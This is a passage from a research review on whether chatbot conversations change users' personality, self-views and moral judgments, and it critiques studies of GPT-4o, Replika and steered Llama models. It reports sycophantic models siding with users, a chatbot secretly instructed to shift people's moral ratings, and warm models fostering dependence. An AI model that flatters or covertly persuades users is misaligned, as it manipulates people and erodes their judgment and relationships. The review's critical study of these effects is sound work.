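| Taking on the system's traits | Towards the displayed profile, usually more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable | Users become more alike |
| Adapting to what machines can process | No clear change in averages | Each person's behaviour varies less from moment to moment |
| Self-story shaped in dialogue | Towards the story that the user prefers or the chatbot suggests | Self-ratings change before friends notice anything |
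| Sycophantic approval | Higher emotional stability, lower agreeableness | Young users mature more slowly than their peers |
| Less practice with people | Lower extraversion, perhaps lower agreeableness | Sociability falls most, and only where AI replaces human contact |
| Disuse of skills | Lower conscientiousness and openness | Scores may hold up until the AI is unavailable |
| Traits need sustained effort | None beyond ordinary ageing | Users and similar non-users change alike |
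| Chatbots drift towards users | Little or none | Differences between users persist or widen |

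## Experiments on single conversations with an AI

If repeated conversations with an AI change a trait, each one should have some effect, however small. A few researchers have looked for such effects by questioning people shortly before and after a chat. Li and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to personality and found that users' self-ratings moved towards the traits of the chatbot they had talked to (self-concept alignment).

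### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

The idea came from research on conversations between people. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024) put 96 people in groups of four and had the members of each group talk in pairs. Partners' ratings of their own traits were more alike after they talked than before. The more two partners converged, the more they enjoyed talking.

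Li and colleagues replaced the human partner with OpenAI's GPT-4o. First, 92 US adults used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how well 20 traits described them. Twelve traits were favourable, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight were unfavourable, such as "cranky" and "vain". A random half of the participants then chatted with the model about personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and the other half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Chats could last from five to fifteen minutes and averaged nine. Afterwards, all participants rated themselves again.

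The researchers did not assign GPT-4o a personality. To measure its default traits, they had it fill in the same scale 100 times and averaged the answers. It scored 87 for trustworthy, 80 for enthusiastic and 9 for jealous. Participants' average ratings of the chatbot after the conversation followed almost the same pattern across the 20 traits (r = .95). People therefore saw roughly the personality that the questionnaire had measured, although they may also have been describing what they expect of any AI.

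To measure how far a participant was from GPT-4o, Li and colleagues took the gap between the two ratings on each trait, ignored its direction, and added up the 20 gaps:

distance = |gap on trait 1| + |gap on trait 2| + … + |gap on trait 20|

They wrote ratings as fractions, so a gap of 30 points counts as 0.30. If Nora gave herself 50 for cheerful and GPT-4o scored 79, that trait would add 0.29 to her distance.

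### How far participants moved

Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832. Across the 20 traits, the typical gap between a participant and GPT-4o shrank by 1.8 percentage points per trait, from about 21 to about 19. The standard deviation between individuals on these traits was around 24 points, so the shift was about 0.07 standard deviations. On Nora's extraversion questionnaire, that shift would be smaller than a one-step change in one of her twelve answers.

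The distance also fell in the impersonal group, from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait. Li and colleagues treat this as no change because it was not statistically significant (p = .279). However, that p-value is corrected for multiple comparisons and would have been just under .05 without the correction, so the impersonal group may well have changed too.

A direct comparison of the two groups is more informative, and it showed a significantly larger shift in the personal group (p = .026), by about one point per trait. The test adjusted for conversation length, and the published averages suggest that the result would have been borderline without that.

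Participants who talked for longer moved further towards GPT-4o (r = .25). This doesn't necessarily mean that longer exposure has a stronger effect, because participants decided when to stop. Those who enjoyed the conversation more probably stayed longer, and enjoyment was correlated with alignment, as it had been in conversations between people.

Self-ratings in the personal group also became more alike. The average distance between two members fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 5%. Li and colleagues treated all 1,035 possible pairs as independent observations when testing this change, but each person appears in 45 of the pairs. The test therefore makes the fall look far more certain than data from 46 people can justify.

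Of the 46 members of the personal group, 33 (72%) told the researchers they had noticed no change in their view of themselves. This could mean that an AI can alter people's self-concept without their knowledge, or only that a change of two points on a hundred-point slider is too small for almost anyone to notice. The chatbot seldom influenced people by describing them, since only 13 of 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits.

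Most of the change in the ratings was unrelated to GPT-4o. Across both groups, the average participant's answers moved up or down by about 8 points per trait between the two occasions. The net movement towards the chatbot was only about a sixth of that.

The effect is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary personality questionnaire, because Li and colleagues picked these 20 traits from the 60 in the earlier research as the most likely to change after a short interaction. That is a sensible way to detect whether there is any effect at all, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much a whole personality would change.

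### Ratings that converge without a conversation

All 92 participants talked to the chatbot, so nobody knows how much their ratings would have changed if they had spent the nine minutes doing something else. This is a serious gap because self-ratings can converge without any conversation.

In *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, Izuma and Kakinuma (2025) had people rate themselves on the 60 traits from the original study, do sums for about ten minutes, and then rate themselves again. Their self-ratings became more alike, although they had been told not to talk to anyone. In a second study, different people rated how positive each trait was, and those ratings also converged. The self-ratings from the first study and the positivity ratings from the second converged with each other too, even though they came from different people answering different questions.

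The explanation is that people answer less erratically the second time. Suppose Nora's settled view is that she is 87% trustworthy, which is also GPT-4o's score. She first answers 77, ten points too low. The second time, she is used to the slider and answers 82, five points too low. Her answer is now half as far from GPT-4o's score, but her opinion of herself hasn't changed. If many participants became more consistent in this way, the group would appear to move towards the chatbot.

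Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, accepted the point and tested how much of their result it explained. They recruited 64 more people, who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, with no conversation between the ratings. Their self-ratings also converged, but less than those of people who had talked to a partner. The difference after a first conversation was 0.28 standard deviations (p = .021). Conversation between people therefore seems to align their self-views, though by less than the original study implied. Some doubt remains because the researchers added the comparison group afterwards instead of assigning people to it at random.

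Nobody has run the same check with a chatbot. Li and colleagues argue that steadier answers can't explain their result because both groups rated themselves twice and only the personal group moved significantly. The comparison between the groups supports their argument, but the difference attributable to talking about personal topics is only one point per trait. Even that difference might arise without any influence from GPT-4o's personality. People who have just spent nine minutes talking about their own lives may know better what they think of themselves, and so answer more steadily than people who have been discussing cats, which would move their ratings closer to GPT-4o's profile. Measuring participants' distance from another profile, such as a different chatbot's, would have helped test this.

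### GPT-4o's traits or simply good ones

GPT-4o's profile is mostly flattering, with higher scores than the average participant for being cheerful, enthusiastic and confident, and lower scores for being selfish, jealous and cranky. Participants who felt better about themselves after a pleasant chat would therefore rate themselves closer to that profile, even if they hadn't copied GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the more flattering score on 16 traits, and participants' average self-rating moved in the flattering direction on 14 of them, including all eight unfavourable traits.

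The other four traits are a better test because GPT-4o scored less favourably on them than participants did. Participants who copied it would therefore describe themselves less favourably.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Away from GPT-4o |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Away from GPT-4o |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Towards GPT-4o |
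| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Towards GPT-4o |

Two moved each way, and all the changes are small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, ratings for "enthusiastic" rose by 5 points, and ratings for "cranky" and "hot-tempered" each fell by 6. These averages combine both groups, so they can't show whether personal conversations had a different effect. They would fit participants simply being in a better mood, and they give little sign that anyone was copying GPT-4o in particular.

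Mood could also explain why people who aligned more enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues propose that alignment helps people read the chatbot accurately, which makes them feel that they share its view of the world and so enjoy the conversation more. But they measured enjoyment only once, after the conversation. Enjoying the chat may have made participants more cheerful and less cranky, and that alone would bring their self-ratings closer to GPT-4o's.

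Li and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' starting distance from GPT-4o's personality and their alignment with it. If GPT-4o's personality were drawing people towards it, those who started furthest away might be expected to move most. Li and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the effect is general, but a lift in mood that affected everyone about equally would explain it at least as easily. With 92 participants, the test is too weak to distinguish between the two explanations.

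An experiment could answer this question by giving chatbots different personalities. If people who talk to a reserved, blunt chatbot come to see themselves as more reserved and blunt, neither a good mood nor steadier answers could explain it. Li and colleagues suggest varying the chatbot's traits in future work. They also describe the alignment they found as a short-term shift.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

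Li and colleagues did not question participants after the day of the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that the effect on moral judgments was still there when they questioned people again two weeks later. Moral judgments are not personality traits, but psychologists expect both to be fairly stable.

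Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong read eight short scenarios, such as one in which a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. They rated each scenario from 1 to 9 for how immoral it was, talked for five minutes to a chatbot running on a language model from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and then rated the scenario again.

For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and had secret instructions to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5, for a stricter view if it was below 5, and in a randomly chosen direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, which served as the control, it talked about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

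| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control scenarios (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

This is weaker evidence of a lasting effect in both directions than it first appears, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and regression to the mean would move them the same way. The control ratings are a poor check on this because their starting average was near the middle of the scale. Some were high and some low, so any falls and rises would largely have cancelled out.

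Teng and colleagues' overall persuasion score has the same flaw. In the scenarios with the persuasive chatbot, they counted any movement in the intended direction as positive, so regression to the mean would raise the score. In the control scenarios, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression would leave the score close to zero.

The researchers addressed this problem in a supplementary analysis. They split the control scenarios by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5, and compared each set with the matching persuasion scenarios. Neither set of control ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the persuaded ratings moved in both directions. The differences were significant for leniency (p = .045) and for strictness (p = .008). This answers the problem well for the immediate effect.

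The control ratings are less convincing as a check against regression to the mean for the two-week effect. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell significantly (p = .005), although no chatbot had argued for leniency. Participants could probably remember their first answer after five minutes but not after two weeks, so regression had time to appear. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that persuasion lasted independently of regression. But the control ratings fell toward the persuaded ones, so the chatbot's measured effect shrank. The persuaded ratings may have stayed level because fading persuasion raised them while regression lowered them.

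The pattern was similar for low ratings but not statistically significant. Teng and colleagues do not report the most useful comparison, which would be between the first and last ratings for persuaded and control scenarios that started equally high or equally low. The change between the second and third ratings was far from significant, although they describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks.

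Even the immediate effect may not be due to the chatbot's arguments. In the control condition, participants spent five minutes on cats and dogs and gave the scenario no further thought. Someone who rates a rude husband 8 out of 9 in a few seconds might settle on 7 after thinking about him for five minutes, whatever the chatbot says. A chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking sides would have been a better comparison.

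The study's title refers to moral values, but participants rated only scenarios they had already seen. If the chatbot had made a participant more lenient in general, he should also judge new cases more leniently, which the study didn't test, and want milder punishments. Participants did rate how severely each person deserved to be punished, and two weeks later persuasion had no overall effect on those ratings. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment. That explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that the chatbot changed some specific answers and not the values behind them.

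The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because they found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to change their mind, and no one asked participants directly whether they had noticed. Participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire only once, so the study could not measure changes in personality. Even if they had repeated it, the questionnaire could hardly have detected a change in agreeableness, because it had just two questions per trait and the two on agreeableness were negatively correlated.

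### Advice that takes the user's side

Many chatbots tend to side with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the forum's readers had blamed the writer.

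The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out what this does to users. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

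People whose chatbot took their side in the real conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot criticised them, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people had less at stake and knew only what they had just read. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had been criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had sided with them. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody had to send it.

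In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the three statements they used to measure willingness to repair. Two were that the participant should apologise and that they should do something to make things better. The third was "I should change certain aspects of myself so that this would not happen again," which bears closely on the theory that approval removes a reason to mature. However, the researchers combined the answers into one score, so the effect on answers to the third statement alone is unknown.

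These experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because the approving chatbot made people more stubborn and how much because the critical one made them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The comparison is still relevant to everyday use, because the approving chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial models did. It shows roughly how criticism would affect people whose chatbot never criticises them, although a friend would rarely be as relentlessly critical as the disapproving chatbot.

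The effect held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, attitudes to AI and Big Five scores, and people with different Big Five traits were not clearly more or less susceptible. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

Participants rated the approving version's answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with a similar question. Many described it as fair or objective. If people act on these preferences, those who hear the most approval will also be more likely to return, so the effect would have more chances to build up.

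The experiments can't show whether the effect builds up. The researchers measured personality only once, after the conversation, as a background characteristic. They then told participants in the live chat that the chatbot's opinion of them had been assigned for the experiment. This was right, since some had just heard that they had treated a friend badly, but it probably would have undone much of any lasting effect. Unwillingness to apologise for one quarrel is a temporary state, and it would be a sign of lower agreeableness only if it spread to other quarrels and continued without the chatbot's encouragement.

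### From one conversation to a trait

The shifts in these experiments cannot simply add up from one conversation to the next. In the personal group, participants' distance from GPT-4o fell by 8.5% in nine minutes. If every conversation closed the same share of the remaining gap and nothing wore off, someone who chatted once a day would close 93% of it within a month. Even if only the difference between personal and impersonal topics is a real effect, they would close about three quarters of it. If the shifts did accumulate this way, heavy users of the same chatbot would by now describe themselves almost identically. Many participants had presumably used chatbots before, yet they began the experiment about 21 points per trait away from GPT-4o.

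Most of the shift must therefore fade, shrink with repetition, or come from mood and steadier answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a 2026 study of what people consider important in life, also describes a temporary change in which participants gave more priority to personal concerns after interacting with language models. But Li and colleagues cite research on conversations between people in which changes in self-concept carried over to later occasions. The clearest sign of an effect lasting two weeks still comes from the lesson in intellectual humility, where the model openly taught people what to aim for.

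A temporary shift can have lasting consequences if the person acts on it before it fades. If Omar feels justified on the evening of a quarrel and never apologises, he may lose the friend who would have told him the next time he was being inconsiderate. That could change the situations he meets afterwards, which could affect his traits for years. None of the experiments tracked people's relationships to test this.

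Experiments on single conversations also can't rule out slow change. Suppose 99% of the shift in the personal group wore off by the next day and 1% stayed. The lasting change would be 0.0007 standard deviations, far too small for any experiment of this kind to detect. If the same change were added every day for a year, the total would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, more than most people's traits change in ten years.

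## Randomized trials of chatbot use lasting several weeks

An effect too small to detect after one conversation might be detectable after twenty. Several research groups have randomly assigned people to use a particular chatbot, or none, for weeks, and measured loneliness, attachment to the chatbot and similar outcomes. None of the main trials appears to have given participants a Big Five questionnaire both before and after, so their evidence about personality traits is indirect.

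### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the largest of these studies, with 3,534 UK adults in two trials. They studied how people respond over time to "relationship-seeking" AI, which behaves as if it wanted to be the user's friend. It makes jokes, professes emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and shows interest in the user's life.

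Simply instructing a model to be friendly would have been unreliable, because participants can ask it to stop. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead, which changes the model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. Using thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one distant, the researchers worked out a fixed list of numbers to add at one of the middle layers. Adding it made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made distant replies more likely. A multiplier, λ, set the dose:

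adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

Llama 3.1 behaved as usual at λ = 0, was warmest at +1 and was coldest at −1. The trials also used −0.5 and +0.5. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated how warm, personal and humanlike the model seemed, and their ratings rose roughly linearly with λ.

The warmer versions were also more sycophantic. On standard tests, which covered a slightly wider range of λ than the trials, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Any effect of warmth in the trials could therefore be partly due to sycophancy.

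In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between daily and single exposure are weaker than comparisons within a trial.

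Before the main trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% an AI designed for companionship. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity, but all participants came from Prolific, whose members probably use AI more than most people.

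Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28, so the warmer half of the scale is close to what people already use.

### Less liking and more attachment

After their first conversation, people with a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) rated it 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with a relationship-avoiding model (λ below 0) rated theirs. The difference shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation, as people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking models and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more.

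Every Friday, participants rated their attachment to the AI by how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less connected to the AI and less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues compare this with a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less.

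The difference between warm and cold models is good evidence that warmth increases attachment. The evidence that attachment grew over time is weaker, because most of the rise came in the final week. On the last Friday, "finished this week" meant that the conversations were ending for good, so the question no longer measured quite the same thing. Sadness did rise faster with warmer models, but that result was barely significant (p = .045).

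At the end of the trial, participants could finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. This choice is a useful check on the questionnaires, but many participants also said goodbye to the coldest model, and the goodbye rate did not differ overall between warm and cold models.

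Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people discuss emotional topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one. "Dependency" seems a strong word for this, because the main analysis counted only the direction of each trend, however slight, and the last Friday would have increased many people's sadness.

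Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were highest at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a very friendly machine puts people off, much as an almost-human robot face can. If effects on traits follow the same curve, an experiment that compared only an ordinary chatbot with an extremely affectionate one could miss an effect that occurs at moderate warmth.

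### No gain in wellbeing

Participants answered questions about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contacts before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. People with relationship-seeking models ended with the same emotional health as people with relationship-avoiding ones, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Relationship-seeking models put people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

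People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, because it ended about the same as people who had only one session, while the political group ended slightly better off. However, the comparison with one-session users is between separate trials, and people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

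The month of conversations did change how people thought about AI. Those with relationship-seeking models saw their AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points out of 100, and became 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. People who had a single session with a relationship-seeking model showed no change in that belief a month later. Changing it may take repeated conversations, or one conversation may change it but the effect may fade within a month.

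### ChatGPT every day for four weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of the same length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk with a neutral ChatGPT voice, or talk with a more expressive one. They also randomized whether each person discussed a personal question each day, an impersonal one, or anything they liked.

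The MIT and OpenAI trial measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or gets in the way of life. It used GPT-4o, and one of its personal topics was what participants were most grateful for. Li and colleagues used the same model and topic in the nine-minute chats that moved people's self-ratings towards GPT-4o's profile. The trial was therefore well suited to testing whether self-concept alignment builds up over 28 days, but self-ratings of traits were not among its outcomes.

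In March 2025 Fang and colleagues reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Their revised paper, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The revised conclusion is easier to trust because the earlier analysis compared people who had used ChatGPT for the same number of minutes, and the voices themselves made people talk for longer. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing people at six minutes a day matched typical voice users with unusually keen text users. This undid much of the benefit of random assignment.

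In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with more problematic use, and they socialised less. Although the trial was randomized, this result isn't a randomized finding, because participants chose how far to go beyond the five minutes. Their average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which accounts only for differences that existed before the trial. Suppose Omar's relationship ends in the second week. He spends his evenings talking to ChatGPT, and by the fourth week he is lonelier than when the trial began. The adjusted analysis would link his loneliness to his heavy use, although the break-up caused both. Heavy use may also have made some people lonelier, but researchers can't separate that effect from cases like Omar's using this trial's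 data.

Across all conditions, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Everyone used ChatGPT, so either change could be due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the same 981 people to see whom they would rather talk to about personal issues. Preferences had shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when conversations turned personal. They also ran two experiments in which people said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then assigned one at random. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had first asked for a human.

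### Replika against word games

Unlike these two studies, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that did a different activity every day. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups typed on a phone or computer by themselves, so the main difference was having something to talk to.

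Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (how satisfied people were with their friendships and social life) or how people thought the task had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is larger than the average effect of therapy on traits, so the null result is weak evidence against small effects.

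The groups differed over time only in their wish for company. After one week and after two, the Replika group was more likely to say that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", but the difference had disappeared by day 21. This is weak evidence against the idea that a companion chatbot satisfies people's need for company and so leads them to withdraw.

Guingrich and Graziano focused mainly on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see something as humanlike. They asked participants whether Replika was conscious, could plan, and could feel pain or love. People who wanted company more on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of .40). Those who saw it as more humanlike also thought it had affected their social lives more (.52), mostly for the better. The researchers conclude that wanting connection leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which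 in turn makes it affect how they interact with other people.

The second step in that argument is doubtful. The trial did not assign participants to see Replika as humanlike, and the "effects" were their own impressions of whether it had helped. On the separate questionnaire about social health, people who saw Replika as humanlike scored no differently from those who did not. Players who saw the word games as humanlike also believed that the games had affected their social lives more (.33). Some people may give generous answers both when asked how humanlike something is and when asked whether it helped them.

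How people perceive a chatbot also depends on their experience with other chatbots. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain test chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of it began to resemble their view of their own companion. The study did not use random assignment, and it tracked participants' perceptions of chatbots rather than of themselves. But it complicates the theory that users take on a system's traits, since two people who talk to the same chatbot may see different personalities in it.

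Four weeks after the Replika trial, 62% of the word-game players who replied had kept playing, compared with 22% of the Replika users. People who take up a companion because a study pays them to are evidently less keen than those who choose one. Some earlier studies also found limited enthusiasm. Guingrich and Graziano describe one by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and liked it less and told it less about themselves as time went on. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, 89 people who talked to newer chatbots about their lives became more attached to them, and also reported that they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

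### Three weeks of approval

One trial lasting several weeks has tested the theory that approval from an AI removes reasons to change. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, recruited about 1,400 US adults and assigned most of them to discuss personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o, in 12 conversations over three weeks. The first version affirmed whatever the user thought, the second set out several views without taking sides, and the third challenged the user. The rest of the participants were assigned no AI. The researchers chose dilemmas in which approval could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or go on neglecting sleep.

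This trial came closest to testing a trait before and after. Participants answered questions about intellectual humility at the start and the end, and the sycophantic and neutral groups differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. Sycophancy also didn't make people significantly more likely to rate themselves above the average person (0.06). Differences of about 0.1 could easily have gone undetected. Still, Mahjabin and Baten raised humility scores by about 0.25 standard deviations in twelve minutes by teaching people what humility is, while three weeks of flattery on other subjects did not lower them by a comparable amount.

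Approval did affect how people felt about their social lives. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew, and this seemed to account for part of the difference in satisfaction, most likely because friends seemed less understanding by comparison. If a chatbot can change the standard by which people judge their friends, it may also change how they rate themselves on a personality questionnaire.

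Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared approval with criticism, so they could not show which of the two had affected people's willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues compared approval with neutrality in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. The questions differed from Cheng and colleagues', but the result suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of the earlier difference.

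Participants' agreeableness made no clear difference to how the sycophantic AI affected them. Ibrahim and colleagues used agreeableness only to check for such a difference, so the trial can't show whether three weeks of the AI's approval made participants less agreeable.

### What the outcomes say about traits

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Personality measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Five levels of warmth | None reported |
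| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, three kinds of topic | Attachment style and emotional avoidance, at the start only |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Ten-item Big Five questionnaire, at the start only; sociability and self-esteem, at the start and end |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | Agreeableness, only to compare users; intellectual humility, at the start and end |

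The sociability questions in the Replika trial come closest to a repeated measure of a Big Five trait. In their published analyses, Guingrich and Graziano do not compare how the two groups changed on these questions, but their data are public, so anyone could make the comparison. Because the sample is small, it would detect only a fairly large effect.

Depression and anxiety are the outcomes that overlap most with a Big Five trait, since both are facets of neuroticism. But the scales in Kirk and colleagues' trials mainly cover recent weeks, so a change in emotional health could have been just a change in mood. The absence of a change is easier to interpret, because if warm AI had raised or lowered neuroticism by 0.2 standard deviations compared with cold AI, emotional health would very probably have moved by more than 0.05.

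Loneliness depends on circumstances as well as personality. Nora would probably feel less lonely if a close friend moved in next door, even if she stayed just as shy. Similarly, time spent socialising depends on who is available as well as on how extraverted someone is.

Attachment and dependence are the weakest evidence about traits, because they concern a single chatbot. Someone can miss Replika badly and still treat everyone else as before. The same goes for seeing an AI as a friend or believing that it is conscious. These outcomes changed most clearly in Kirk and colleagues' trials, but Nora could change on all of them and still give the same answers on her Big Five questionnaire.

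### Whether a month is long enough

Some changes in trait scores appear within a month. In therapy, most of the change comes in the first month, and people who started coaching with PEACH had changed more after four weeks than people still waiting to start. If conversation with an AI companion changed traits this quickly, a trial like Kirk and colleagues' should be able to detect it. Judging by their margin of error for emotional health, a personality questionnaire given before and after could probably have detected a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between warm and cold AI, roughly a quarter of the average effect of therapy.

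Even so, participants did not spend very long with the chatbots. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. The average ChatGPT user in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about two and a half hours. If Nora talks to a companion for half an hour every night, she exceeds either total within a week. The Heidelberg programme that raised emotional stability had 16 hours of group sessions, plus daily tasks.

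Some responses to a chatbot do change within days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some models had information about the user from a questionnaire or earlier conversations, and others had none. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful and competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had this information. However, everyone used the AI for the same five days, so the study estimated the effect of repeated use by comparing earlier days with later ones, not by random assignment. The study also measured these changes in people's views of the AI, which they may revise more readily than their views of themselves.

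None of these trials would detect a slower effect. If 1% of the shift that Li and colleagues found lasted after each daily conversation, self-ratings would move by only 0.02 standard deviations in four weeks.

Paid volunteers may also respond differently from people who choose to use a companion chatbot. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people rated support from an AI as better than support from a human only if they had asked for an AI. Li and colleagues' results suggest that enjoyment may help change how people see themselves. If so, trials that assign a chatbot to everyone would understate the effect on enthusiasts.

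Some effects could also begin after a trial ends. Over three or four weeks, AI use did not detectably reduce the time people spent with others (Ibrahim and colleagues) or their social health (Kirk and colleagues). But participants in both trials were more inclined to turn to AI, for advice in one and for companionship in the other. If people act on that inclination for years, they may see less of their friends, and their traits could change as a result.

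## Surveys and follow-up studies of people who already use AI companions

Many people who already use AI companions have done so for much longer than any trial has lasted. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Almost half had been using it for more than a year. However, they chose to use a chatbot rather than being assigned to, so any difference between them and other people may have existed before they started, and may even be why they started.

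### Which people use AI, and for what

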